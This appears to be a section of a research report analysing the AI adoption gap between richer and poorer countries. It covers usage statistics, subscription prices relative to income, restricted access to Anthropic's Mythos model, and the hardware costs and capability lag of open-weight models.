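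Where traffic is too low for a reliable estimate, Microsoft combines neighbouring countries and gives them all the same figure. Nigeria, with 238 million people, has the same share as Ghana, Mali, Togo and eight other West African countries (10.1% in early 2026), so the data cannot show whether adoption is higher in Nigeria or Ghana.

The blending in step 2 mainly affects parts of Europe, where many people opt out. It pulls the results for those places towards the world average, so if Europeans use AI more than most, the true gap between North and South is wider than the published one.

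### How far the Global South is behind

Microsoft has published four sets of averages so far. The 2025 figures come from its adoption report for that year, and the early 2026 figures come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released the second-quarter report on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A summary by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) gives that report's averages.

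| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In the first quarter of 2026, adoption rose by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Microsoft emphasises this widening gap, noting that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North. Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, it grew slightly faster in the South in relative terms, by about 5.2% against 4.7%.

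The gap in points can widen even if the South is not falling further behind. If two groups follow the same S-shaped curve a fixed number of years apart, the gap widens while both are on the lower part of the curve and closes later, as the leader slows down. The ratio of the leader's adoption to the follower's should fall throughout. It has instead stayed roughly constant or risen a little, which suggests that the South's lag in years is getting longer.

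The logistic formula gives a rough estimate of that lag. The estimate assumes that both groups will eventually reach a ceiling of 80%, and it bases each group's speed on its growth between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. On those assumptions, the North had the South's current share about 2.6 years earlier, in autumn 2023. The South would need about 3.4 years to reach the North's current share, because its share is growing more slowly. With a common ceiling of 50% or 100%, the first estimate stays between 2.5 and 2.7 years and the second between 3.3 and 3.9.

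The lag estimated by projecting the curve backward is probably too long. The same curve implies that about 13% of the North was using generative AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the real share was close to zero. Adoption must have grown faster at first than the curve implies, so the North reached 16.2% later than autumn 2023. If adoption had risen in a straight line from zero at ChatGPT's release to 22.9% in spring 2025, the North would have reached 16.2% in mid-2024, making the lag just under two years.

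A lag of two to four years is much shorter than the ten years in Coefficient Giving's model, and close to the gap of about four years in Comin and Mestieri's fitted lines for technologies invented around 1970. But this lag is in how many people use AI at all, measured at a low level of adoption, while Coefficient Giving's figure is for the automation of whole economies. And if the South's ceiling turns out to be 25%, adoption there will never reach the North's current level.

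It is easy to misjudge this early how high adoption can go. Misra and colleagues noticed that most rich countries had shares between 25% and 45%, with growth flattening as incomes rose, and suggested that adoption might have a ceiling under current conditions. By mid-2026, the ten leading countries were all above 43%, and the United Arab Emirates, a high-income country, was at 73.3%.

### Differences among middle-income countries

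The averages hide large differences. The table shows eight middle-income countries, with the share of internet users who used AI in the last column.

| Country | AI User Share, first half of 2025 | AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 | Change (percentage points) | Share of internet users, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 21.2% | 26.5% | +5.3 | – |
| Malaysia | 18.3% | 21.8% | +3.5 | 18.6% |
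| Philippines | 17.1% | 20.1% | +3.0 | 20.2% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% | +3.5 | 18.3% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | +3.4 | 20.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 12.7% | 15.9% | +3.2 | 13.5% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% | +2.4 | 15.9% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | +0.9 | 21.7% |

Viet Nam is almost level with the Global North's average of 27.5% and gained slightly more over the period than the United States (5.3 points against 5.0). Kenya gained less than one point, so a single "Global South" figure describes neither country.

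Across all countries, AI use rises strongly with income. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between user share and GDP per person, where 1 means identical rankings. Among the eight countries in the table, the correlation is only about 0.24. Kazakhstan, for example, has five times India's income per person but a lower share of AI users. Eight hand-picked countries are weak evidence, but income clearly does not determine the order within the middle-income group.

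A country's AI use can grow quickly from a low base and still be low. Thailand's share of AI users grew by 36% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the second-fastest rate in the world, but only to 12.4%, which put it 87th out of 147. The Thai news site Posttoday (2026) mistakenly reported in its headline that Thailand had the world's second-highest share.

### How much of the gap is internet access

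Someone without an internet connection can't use ChatGPT, so part of the gap between North and South is really a gap in access. In Microsoft's figures, 90.1% of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. Dividing the user shares for the first quarter of 2026 by these percentages gives the share of internet users who use AI:

- Global North: 27.5% / 0.901 = 30.5%
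- Global South: 15.4% / 0.657 = 23.4%

The gap falls from 12.1 points to about 7, and the ratio falls from 1.79 to 1.30. By this arithmetic, internet access accounts for around half of the difference, and differences in usage among people who are already online account for the rest.

Misra and colleagues found that in the 15 countries with the lowest internet use (among countries with their own estimates), an average of 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Pakistan, 10% of working-age people used AI, but 33% of internet users did. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle in such countries is lack of access rather than lack of demand.

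Connecting the people still offline in a poor country would probably not produce the same rate of AI use as among those already online, because the people who get online first tend to be richer, younger and better educated. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that new users may differ in this way.

The calculation is also partly circular. According to Microsoft's quarterly reports, the user share is already adjusted for internet penetration. The published formula instead uses computers per person, which closely follows internet access. In either case, Microsoft's adjustment lowers the user share for countries with few connections, and dividing by internet access then partly reverses this.

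Using a regional average for a single country can produce a badly wrong estimate, as it does for Burundi, a low-income country. Microsoft assigns Burundi the East African average of 6.4%, but so few Burundians are online that this would mean 55% of the country's internet users use AI, a higher share than in France or Norway. Kenya's figure of 21.7% is more believable because Kenya has its own estimate, but it also depends heavily on the adjustment for computers and phones.

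As an outside check, Misra and colleagues compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT". They found exceptionally high interest in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, and took this as support for their measure. Sri Lanka is an odd example, because Microsoft's own table ranks it 140th, with a user share of 7.3%. Sri Lankans who are online may be curious about AI, or the telemetry may miss many of them.

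### Users, visits and conversations

The World Bank's web-traffic count seems more encouraging, with middle-income countries supplying more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. It is compatible with the other figures because it measures total traffic, while they measure shares of the population. About two-thirds of India's 1.46 billion people are of working age, so a user share of 17.6% means roughly 170 million users. The United States has a much higher share, 31.3%, but only about 70 million users. By Microsoft's averages, more than two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South.

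The gap between richer and poorer countries is wider in visits than in users, which hints that users in richer countries use AI more intensively. High-income countries have about 17% of the world's people but produced most of the roughly 60% of ChatGPT traffic that came from outside middle-income countries. Their traffic per person was six to seven times that of middle-income countries, or about five times if China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, is left out. Yet the share of people using AI, by Microsoft's count, is less than twice as high in the Global North as in the Global South.

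The country groups do not match exactly, and counting website visits misses phone apps, which probably matter more in poorer countries. Even so, the large difference between five times the traffic and less than twice the users suggests that users in rich countries also use AI more often. That would fit the historical pattern of early arrival and lighter use.

Traffic counts can also mislead in small countries, where a few very heavy users can raise the average. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis topped the World Bank's ranking of ChatGPT traffic per internet user, and Misra and colleagues suspect that such users are the reason. They would affect a count of users much less.

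AI companies' usage logs can show what people do with the technology. For its Economic Index, Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by country and by task. The September 2025 report divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries covered, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. Singapore, a high-income country, scored about 4.6, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India still had the second-largest share of global Claude use, at 7.2%, behind the United States at 21.6%.

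Singapore's use of Claude per person was about 17 times India's, but its share of AI users in Microsoft's data was only about four times India's. Income also seemed to matter more in Anthropic's data, where use per person was about 0.7% higher for every 1% of extra income. At that rate, Brazil would use Claude about 2.6 times as much per person as India, but Microsoft's user shares for the two countries are almost the same. The datasets differ partly because Anthropic measures the amount of use while Microsoft counts users, and partly because Claude appeals especially to programmers and professionals.

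Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. People in countries with little use per person were more likely to hand Claude a whole task, while those in high-use countries more often worked through it with Claude. Narrow use by a skilled minority could explain both India's large total and its low score.

OpenAI's research covers a broader public. In a study of ChatGPT's consumer users, also published in September 2025, OpenAI's economists and outside colleagues found that use had grown especially fast over the previous year in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000. That range includes Brazil, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, along with many high-income countries, but excludes India, Indonesia and Kenya. The study ended at about the time Microsoft's series began, so the better-off middle-income countries may have caught up somewhat before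 then. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and if most use is personal, a high user share is weak evidence of an effect on productivity.

### Whether better language performance drives adoption

People who cannot get useful answers in their own language have little reason to use a chatbot. Microsoft argues that models' improvement in local languages was one of the key drivers of the rapid growth of AI use in Asia, which has 12 of the 15 countries where use is growing fastest. Its main evidence is that models have become much better at MMMLU, a test made up of the same knowledge questions in 14 languages other than English.

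The test includes Hindi, Bengali, Portuguese, Indonesian and Swahili, but not Thai, Turkish or Vietnamese, the languages of three of the fastest-growing middle-income countries. The growth rates below are relative to each country's starting share and are approximate because of rounding.

| Country | Main language in the test? | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
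| Thailand | No | 9.1% | 12.4% | 36% |
| Türkiye | No | 13.4% | 17.4% | 30% |
| Viet Nam | No | 21.2% | 26.5% | 25% |
| India | Yes (Hindi, Bengali) | 14.2% | 17.6% | 24% |
| Brazil | Yes (Portuguese) | 15.6% | 19.1% | 23% |
| Indonesia | Yes (Indonesian) | 11.7% | 14.1% | 21% |
| Kenya | Yes (Swahili) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 11% |
| *South Korea (high-income)* | Yes (Korean) | 25.9% | 37.1% | 43% |
| *Japan (high-income)* | Yes (Japanese) | 16.7% | 22.5% | 34% |

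Adoption grew faster in all three countries whose languages are missing from the benchmark than in the four middle-income countries whose languages it includes. This does not refute Microsoft's explanation, because models may well have improved in Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese too. But the benchmark provides no evidence for that explanation in these three countries.

Countries that share a language make a better comparison because any improvement in the models reaches all of them at once. Among three neighbouring Spanish-speaking countries, user shares grew by 26% in El Salvador, 20% in Guatemala and 13% in Honduras, so something other than Spanish must explain the difference. Evidence from English-speaking Africa also suggests that other factors matter. English is an official language in Kenya and the language AI models have always handled best, yet Kenya has one of the lowest user shares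 among the countries with their own estimates.

South Korea offers the strongest case that a model's ability in the local language affects adoption. On a benchmark using the country's university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. The country's user share rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second half and 37.1% in early 2026. It reached 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

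Microsoft also credits South Korean government policy, including a new national AI committee and an AI law, and a craze in April 2025 for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. That craze brought in millions of first-time users and hardly depended on how well the model wrote Korean. Because these causes overlapped in time, the national totals cannot separate their effects.

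Better performance in Japanese only partly explains the timing of adoption in Japan. On a widely used knowledge test, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o in August 2024, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. Adoption was still only 16.7% in the first half of 2025, which suggests that this improvement was not enough by itself. Adoption then rose to 19.1%, 22.5% and 24.7% after the release of GPT-5, which scored 87% in Japanese on a harder version of the test, slightly above its score in English. Perhaps a chatbot has to be about as good in Japanese as in English before many people switch to it, but Microsoft says only that the growth is "consistent with" better models, and also mentions new national policies and a wider choice of AI products.

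Microsoft attributes growth across Asia to long-term investment in digital infrastructure, national AI strategies and consumers' willingness to try new technology, as well as better language performance, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. Microsoft also points to widespread smartphones and to surveys that found positive attitudes to AI in Thailand and Türkiye. These conditions could explain rapid growth in both countries even if better performance in Thai and Turkish had played no part.

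Better language performance is therefore a plausible cause of adoption, and probably an important one in South Korea, but the country figures do not show how much it contributed. A stronger test would be to check, within a multilingual country such as India, whether use rose faster among speakers of the languages in which a new model had improved most. AI companies could run this test on their own logs, which record the language of each conversation.

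## What sellers' prices and terms show about commercial access

Companies that sell AI have to publish their prices and where they do business, so their price lists and announcements show when a product arrived in a country more precisely than usage logs can. They are weaker evidence of how widely the product was used afterward, because companies choose which user numbers to announce and when.

### How companies sell access

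Most people start with a chatbot's free tier, which limits how much they can use it. A subscription raises the limits and often adds better models. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists three paid plans with their US prices as of January 2026. Go, at $8 a month, allowed ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free tier, with GPT-5.2 Instant. Plus, at $20, added GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model for harder problems. Only Pro, at $200, gave full access to GPT-5.2 Pro, the most powerful model in the range.

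Developers usually pay for each token their software sends to the model or receives from it. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for one of the company's most capable models, lists prices from $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. Suppose the Brazilian hospital described earlier could buy a model at those rates to draft its 2,000 discharge summaries a month. If each summary took 3,000 tokens of notes and produced a letter of 500 tokens, the monthly bill would be $88, compared with $8,000 for Plus subscriptions for all 400 doctors. But to pay by use, the hospital would need programmers to connect the model to its records.

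Cloud companies such as Amazon resell other developers' models, so a firm that already rents servers from them can add AI to the same bill. Mobile operators similarly bundle AI subscriptions with consumers' phone plans. Perplexity, an American company whose chatbot answers questions by searching the web, has made deals with more than 25 operators, according to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*.

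### India's free subscriptions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025, before any other country, at ₹399 a month. (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) mistakenly gave this as the yearly price.) In July, Google had offered students its AI Pro plan for free, and the mobile operator Airtel had begun to offer Perplexity Pro for free, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI announces one-year ChatGPT Go subscription for free in India*. In October, Google extended its free offer to customers of Reliance Jio, Airtel's larger rival, as Bordoloi (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*. OpenAI then made Go free for a year.

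| Offer in India | Start | Free period | Advertised value | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro for Airtel customers | July 2025 | 12 months | ₹17,000 | Closed to new users on 16 January 2026 |
| Google AI Pro for Jio customers | October 2025 | 18 months | ₹35,100 | Earliest subscriptions run until spring 2027 |
| ChatGPT Go | 4 November 2025 | 12 months | ₹4,788 | Ads since August 2026; first free years ended in November 2026 |

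Airtel's offer of a free year of Perplexity has the best published figures. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports estimates from the app-analytics firms Sensor Tower and Appfigures. Airtel had 360 million customers, and Indians downloaded the Perplexity app 56 million times in the seven months the offer was open. Monthly users rose from an average of about 2.6 million in the first half of 2025 to a peak of 22 million in October. Downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed roughly flat, so a general surge of interest in AI does not explain the increase.

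After the offer closed, downloads fell by more than 90%, but the app still had about 14 million monthly users in July 2026. Its monthly revenue from Indian app users grew from about $70,000 in December 2025 to $156,000 in July 2026. That is still small, equivalent to roughly 10,000 subscriptions at the full price of about $200 a year, although Begeek's headline calls the offer a gamble that is starting to pay off. Some of the revenue may come from people who forgot to cancel before the free plan renewed, whom Sensor Tower cannot distinguish from willing customers.

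In any case, July was too early to tell how many people would keep using Perplexity once they had to pay, because everyone who joined at the October peak still had free access. That will only become clear after the last free subscriptions end in January 2027.

The effect of OpenAI's free year is harder to isolate. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026), but that total includes people on every plan. Microsoft's estimates suggest that the giveaways did little to increase the number of AI users. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 3.4 percentage points in India, about as much as in Brazil, where it rose by 3.5. But Microsoft's method could easily miss a change among phone users, and the free plans may have led existing users to use AI more.

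The terms have become less generous. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ads for adults in India on both the free tier and Go, having already brought them to Mexico and Brazil. It presents advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT free or cheap. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warned on 1 December that the free year of Go renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. Kanchwala, in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that some users who try to cancel are offered three months at ₹99 a month. The offer may appear after a subscriber complains about the price and names Google's Gemini as the alternative.

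### What a subscription costs relative to income

The table compares the prices of two OpenAI plans with average monthly income in four countries, using the World Bank's figures for 2025. OpenAI sets local prices for Go in some markets, so the table shows what Go would cost at both its US and Indian prices. The Indian price is about $4.50, assuming 88 rupees to the dollar, close to the exchange rate when the plan launched.

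| Country | Monthly income per person | Plus at $20 | Go at the US price ($8) | Go at the Indian price ($4.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $879 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Indonesia | $427 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| India | $230 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Kenya | $183 | 10.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

Plus costs 0.3% of average income in Singapore, a high-income country. To take the same share of average income in India, it would have to cost about 70 cents a month. Go, a more limited product, takes nearly seven times that share at its Indian price. The ₹99 retention offer, at about 0.5% of average Indian income, is much closer to the share Plus takes in Singapore.

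OpenAI has discounted its cheapest paid plan in India but not its standard one. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rolls Out Low-Cost ‘ChatGPT Go’ for Indian Users* lists Plus, the standard plan, at ₹1,999 a month when Go launched. At the same exchange rate, that is about $22.70, or 9.9% of average income, which is slightly more than Americans pay. Tax may explain the difference, because Indian retail prices usually include it and American ones do not.

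These percentages are based on an average across all residents, including children and people without paid work. A Kenyan software developer might find Plus cheap, while a shop assistant in the same city might be unable to afford Go.

### Why last year's capability spreads faster than the frontier

Subscription prices have barely changed, but the cost of a given level of performance has fallen sharply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The monthly bill for 100 such questions would have fallen from $30, which is 13% of average income in India,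 to 4 cents.

That example is a 750-fold fall, much faster than Epoch's overall rate. Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found that the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a second.

The rate determines how long a poorer country waits before a capability is as affordable there as it already is in a richer one. If the richer country's income per person is R times as high, and the price falls 13-fold a year, the wait is:

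Wait in years = ln(R) / ln(13)

Singapore's income per person is about 30 times India's, so India would wait 16 months for the price to fall by that factor. Brazil would wait about ten months and Kenya about 17. If the price fell only 3.23-fold a year, India would wait nearly three years. These delays are short by historical standards, but they cover only the price of using a model and leave out computers, connections and training.

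The newest model does not become affordable in the same way, because the 13-fold fall is in the price of reaching a fixed score, and the best models keep improving. OpenAI's $200 Pro plan, the only one with full access to its best model in January 2026, cost 87% of average income in India and more than 100% in Kenya. Within a year or two, the same performance may be cheap enough for a free tier, but by then a better model will be at the top of the price list. On the calculation above, the price of each capability would fall to a given share of income in India 16 months after it did in Singapore. That delay would shrink only if India's income caught up or prices fell faster.

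Sellers also decide how much of the saving to pass on. OpenAI still charges ₹399 for Go, so its Indian subscribers have gained better models but not a lower price. Competition, including from models that people can run themselves, limits how much of the saving a company can keep. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

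### Countries and customers left out

OpenAI expanded Go quickly. By late October 2025 it offered the plan in 89 countries, including Indonesia, Egypt and Madagascar, according to Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India*. By mid-January 2026, five months after the Indian launch, OpenAI had extended Go to 170 countries besides India, and it then announced that it would offer the plan everywhere ChatGPT is available.

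AI companies publish lists of the countries they support, and a country may be absent because of sanctions, local law or the company's own policy. The largest country missing from OpenAI's list is China, where it does not offer ChatGPT. People in unsupported countries may still have access to AI from other companies. Microsoft estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek has about half the market in Belarus and Cuba. Both are upper-middle-income countries under US sanctions, so many people there may be using DeepSeek because American services are hard to get.

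A customer in a country on the list may still be unable to pay. A monthly subscription usually needs a card or account that accepts repeated online charges, sometimes from a foreign company, and many people in middle-income countries have neither. Even a free year that renews automatically can exclude them if the company asks for payment details at sign-up. A mobile operator's bundle avoids this problem because the operator can already collect money from its customers, including those who pay in advance. But the operator chooses the product. Airtel's agreement with Perplexity was exclusive, so customers of other Indian operators could not get the same offer.

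### A model for selected organisations

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Other organisations could not buy access, even if they had the money. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By June, the organisations in the programme had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks told the Brazilian newspaper Folha that work that used to take two years had taken four months.

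Britain, a high-income country, was among the first in line for Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that an Anthropic executive said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get the model within a week. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. India was the only middle-income country among the seven that NDTV named. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that fewer than ten Indian organisations were included, among them both government bodies and private firms.

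Ten days after the expansion, the US government showed that it could close this channel overnight. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, including Americans. Fable is the version for the general public, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government apparently feared a technique for getting around them. The company objected that the technique was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the order did not follow a transparent or fair process.

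The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, but it exposed a risk for any business abroad that builds on an American model. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, has agreed to build Claude-based products for clients in finance, healthcare and government. If the US government cut off access to the model used in one of these products, clients who had never dealt with Anthropic could lose the service.

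US companies regained access first. In late June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to some of them, according to InfoMoney's *Governo dos EUA autoriza Anthropic a liberar Mythos para algumas empresas americanas* (2026). In mid-July India's top IT official said India was still seeking access and was in talks with Anthropic and US authorities. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, described US export restrictions as a major obstacle. Meanwhile, CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, was testing software with other models that reportedly offered 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities.

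This is hard to reconcile with the June report that Indian government bodies already had the model. The June sources may have meant state-owned companies or agencies other than CERT-In, or the US order may have interrupted the arrangement. CERT-In itself had access by early November, according to IT ministry sources in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. That was about seven months after the first partners began. The sources said CERT-In would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem."

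Latin American governments fared worse. Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials from seven countries, including Brazil, said in September that they were struggling to get Mythos, and that OpenAI's rival programme, Daybreak, was just as hard to enter. Mexico and Colombia also lacked access. Two Brazilian officials said Anthropic had told them that admission depended on its senior leadership. The White House had promised priority access to American technology to members of Pax Silica, a US supply-chain initiative. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador had all joined, but they had no access either.

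India is therefore the only middle-income country with publicly reported access to Mythos. Others could have it too, since NDTV named fewer than half the countries in the June expansion and neither company publishes a full list of participants. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom have an interest in pressuring the companies.

### Security reasons and the cost of waiting

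Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because the same skill helps attackers and defenders. In June the company said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It chose partners whose software matters most, estimating that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many maintain code that governments and businesses around the world rely on, so a fix made in California can also protect a bank in Nairobi.

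A fix protects a bank only after the bank installs it. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at the Brazilian university Insper, told Folha that attackers can study a published fix and reconstruct the original flaw within days, and often within hours. Many fixes released in a short time could therefore endanger organisations that are slow to update. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026) warns that small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile-money operators could face faster attacks on many institutions at once. It cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that financial-sector cybersecurity rules are often inadequate in developing economies.

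Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that countries outside the programme also miss the early warnings and the chance to evaluate a model before its risks spread. India's central bank had to prepare without either. Kawale and Panda (2026) reported in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* that in June it gave the country's banks until the end of the month to assess the threat from Mythos.

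Anthropic's criterion does not fully explain who was left out. Brazil has 213 million people, so an attack on its main banking or electricity systems could easily affect 100 million. Security standards may account for some of the delay, since every organisation has to meet Anthropic's requirements before it gets the model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency took more than two months to meet them, and Estado de Minas' *UE obtém acesso ao Mythos* (2026) did not report the EU's access until 10 September. But the Brazilian officials described waiting for Anthropic's leadership to decide, not failing a security check.

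How much a delay matters depends on how long the restricted model stays ahead. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. CERT-In got Mythos about a month before the start of that period, so it had little time to find and fix flaws before attackers might have similar tools, and Brazil had even less time.

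Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 and the advanced cyber abilities of several other models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A small lender in Kenya no longer has to wait for an invitation, but it still has to pass Anthropic's vetting and pay the same dollar prices as a bank in New York.

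## What downloads and deployments show about open-weight models

In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off its newest models for every customer because customers used them over the internet and had no copies. Nobody can do this to an open-weight model once users have downloaded it, and the developer may have no logs of how they use it. Researchers instead track downloads, traffic through hosting services, and the new models people build from existing ones.

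### From a file to a working service

A download of an open-weight model is a set of files containing its weights, also called parameters. Most developers publish these files on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data.

A model's licence sets out what users may do with its files. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) compares the main licences. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Alibaba releases its Qwen family under Apache 2.0, both of which let anyone use, change and sell the model. Other licences are stricter. A company that sells access to Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, needs a separate agreement once revenue exceeds $20 million. Google reserved the right to restrict the use of its early Gemma models remotely, but released Gemma 4 under an Apache licence. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

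Open-weight models are rarely open-source in the full sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A user can run and change such a model but cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on.

Developers fine-tune an open-weight model to make it work better in a local language. This means training it further on text such as Kazakh newspapers or Portuguese clinical notes, which produces a derivative model. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch because the original model already has broad knowledge and skills.

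Finally, someone has to run the model. A user without suitable machines can pay a hosting company, often in another country. This resembles an ordinary commercial sale, except that several companies can host the same model, so a customer who has a dispute with one can switch to another.

### The machines a large model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely the computer stores each one:

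Memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a Moonshot announcement quoted by the software developer Willison. The table shows how many Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, it would take to hold the model.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5,600 GB | 40 |
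| 8 | 2,800 GB | 20 |
| 4 | 1,400 GB | 10 |

Storing each number in fewer bits rounds it, which can make the model less accurate. Even at 4 bits, ten chips would be too few in practice, because they also need memory for the text the model is working on. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a realistic minimum is two servers, or sixteen chips.

If each chip costs $30,000, sixteen would cost $480,000, or $10,000 a month over four years, excluding electricity and staff. The Brazilian hospital described earlier could draft its 2,000 monthly discharge summaries for $88 a month by paying a commercial supplier for each token. It would need to draft about 227,000 summaries a month before buying the chips became cheaper. A national health service might have that much work, but a single hospital would need another reason to own the chips, such as a law requiring patient records to stay on site.

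Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time (Lambert and Brand 2026, *The ATOM Report*). This reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

A cheaper option is a distilled model, a small model that a developer trains to imitate a large one's answers. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 needs 16 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. The full model needs about 336 gigabytes. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the full model scored 71.5% on a test of PhD-level science and the distilled one 62.1%. Many users accept that loss, and by May 2026 people had downloaded the distilled version 24.7 million times, almost exactly as often as the original.

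### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that relies on open models but won't use Chinese ones is therefore about twice as far behind.

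The lag between open-weight models and the frontier grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. An average over several releases is steadier, and Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that the leading open model in this field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

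The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a new task.

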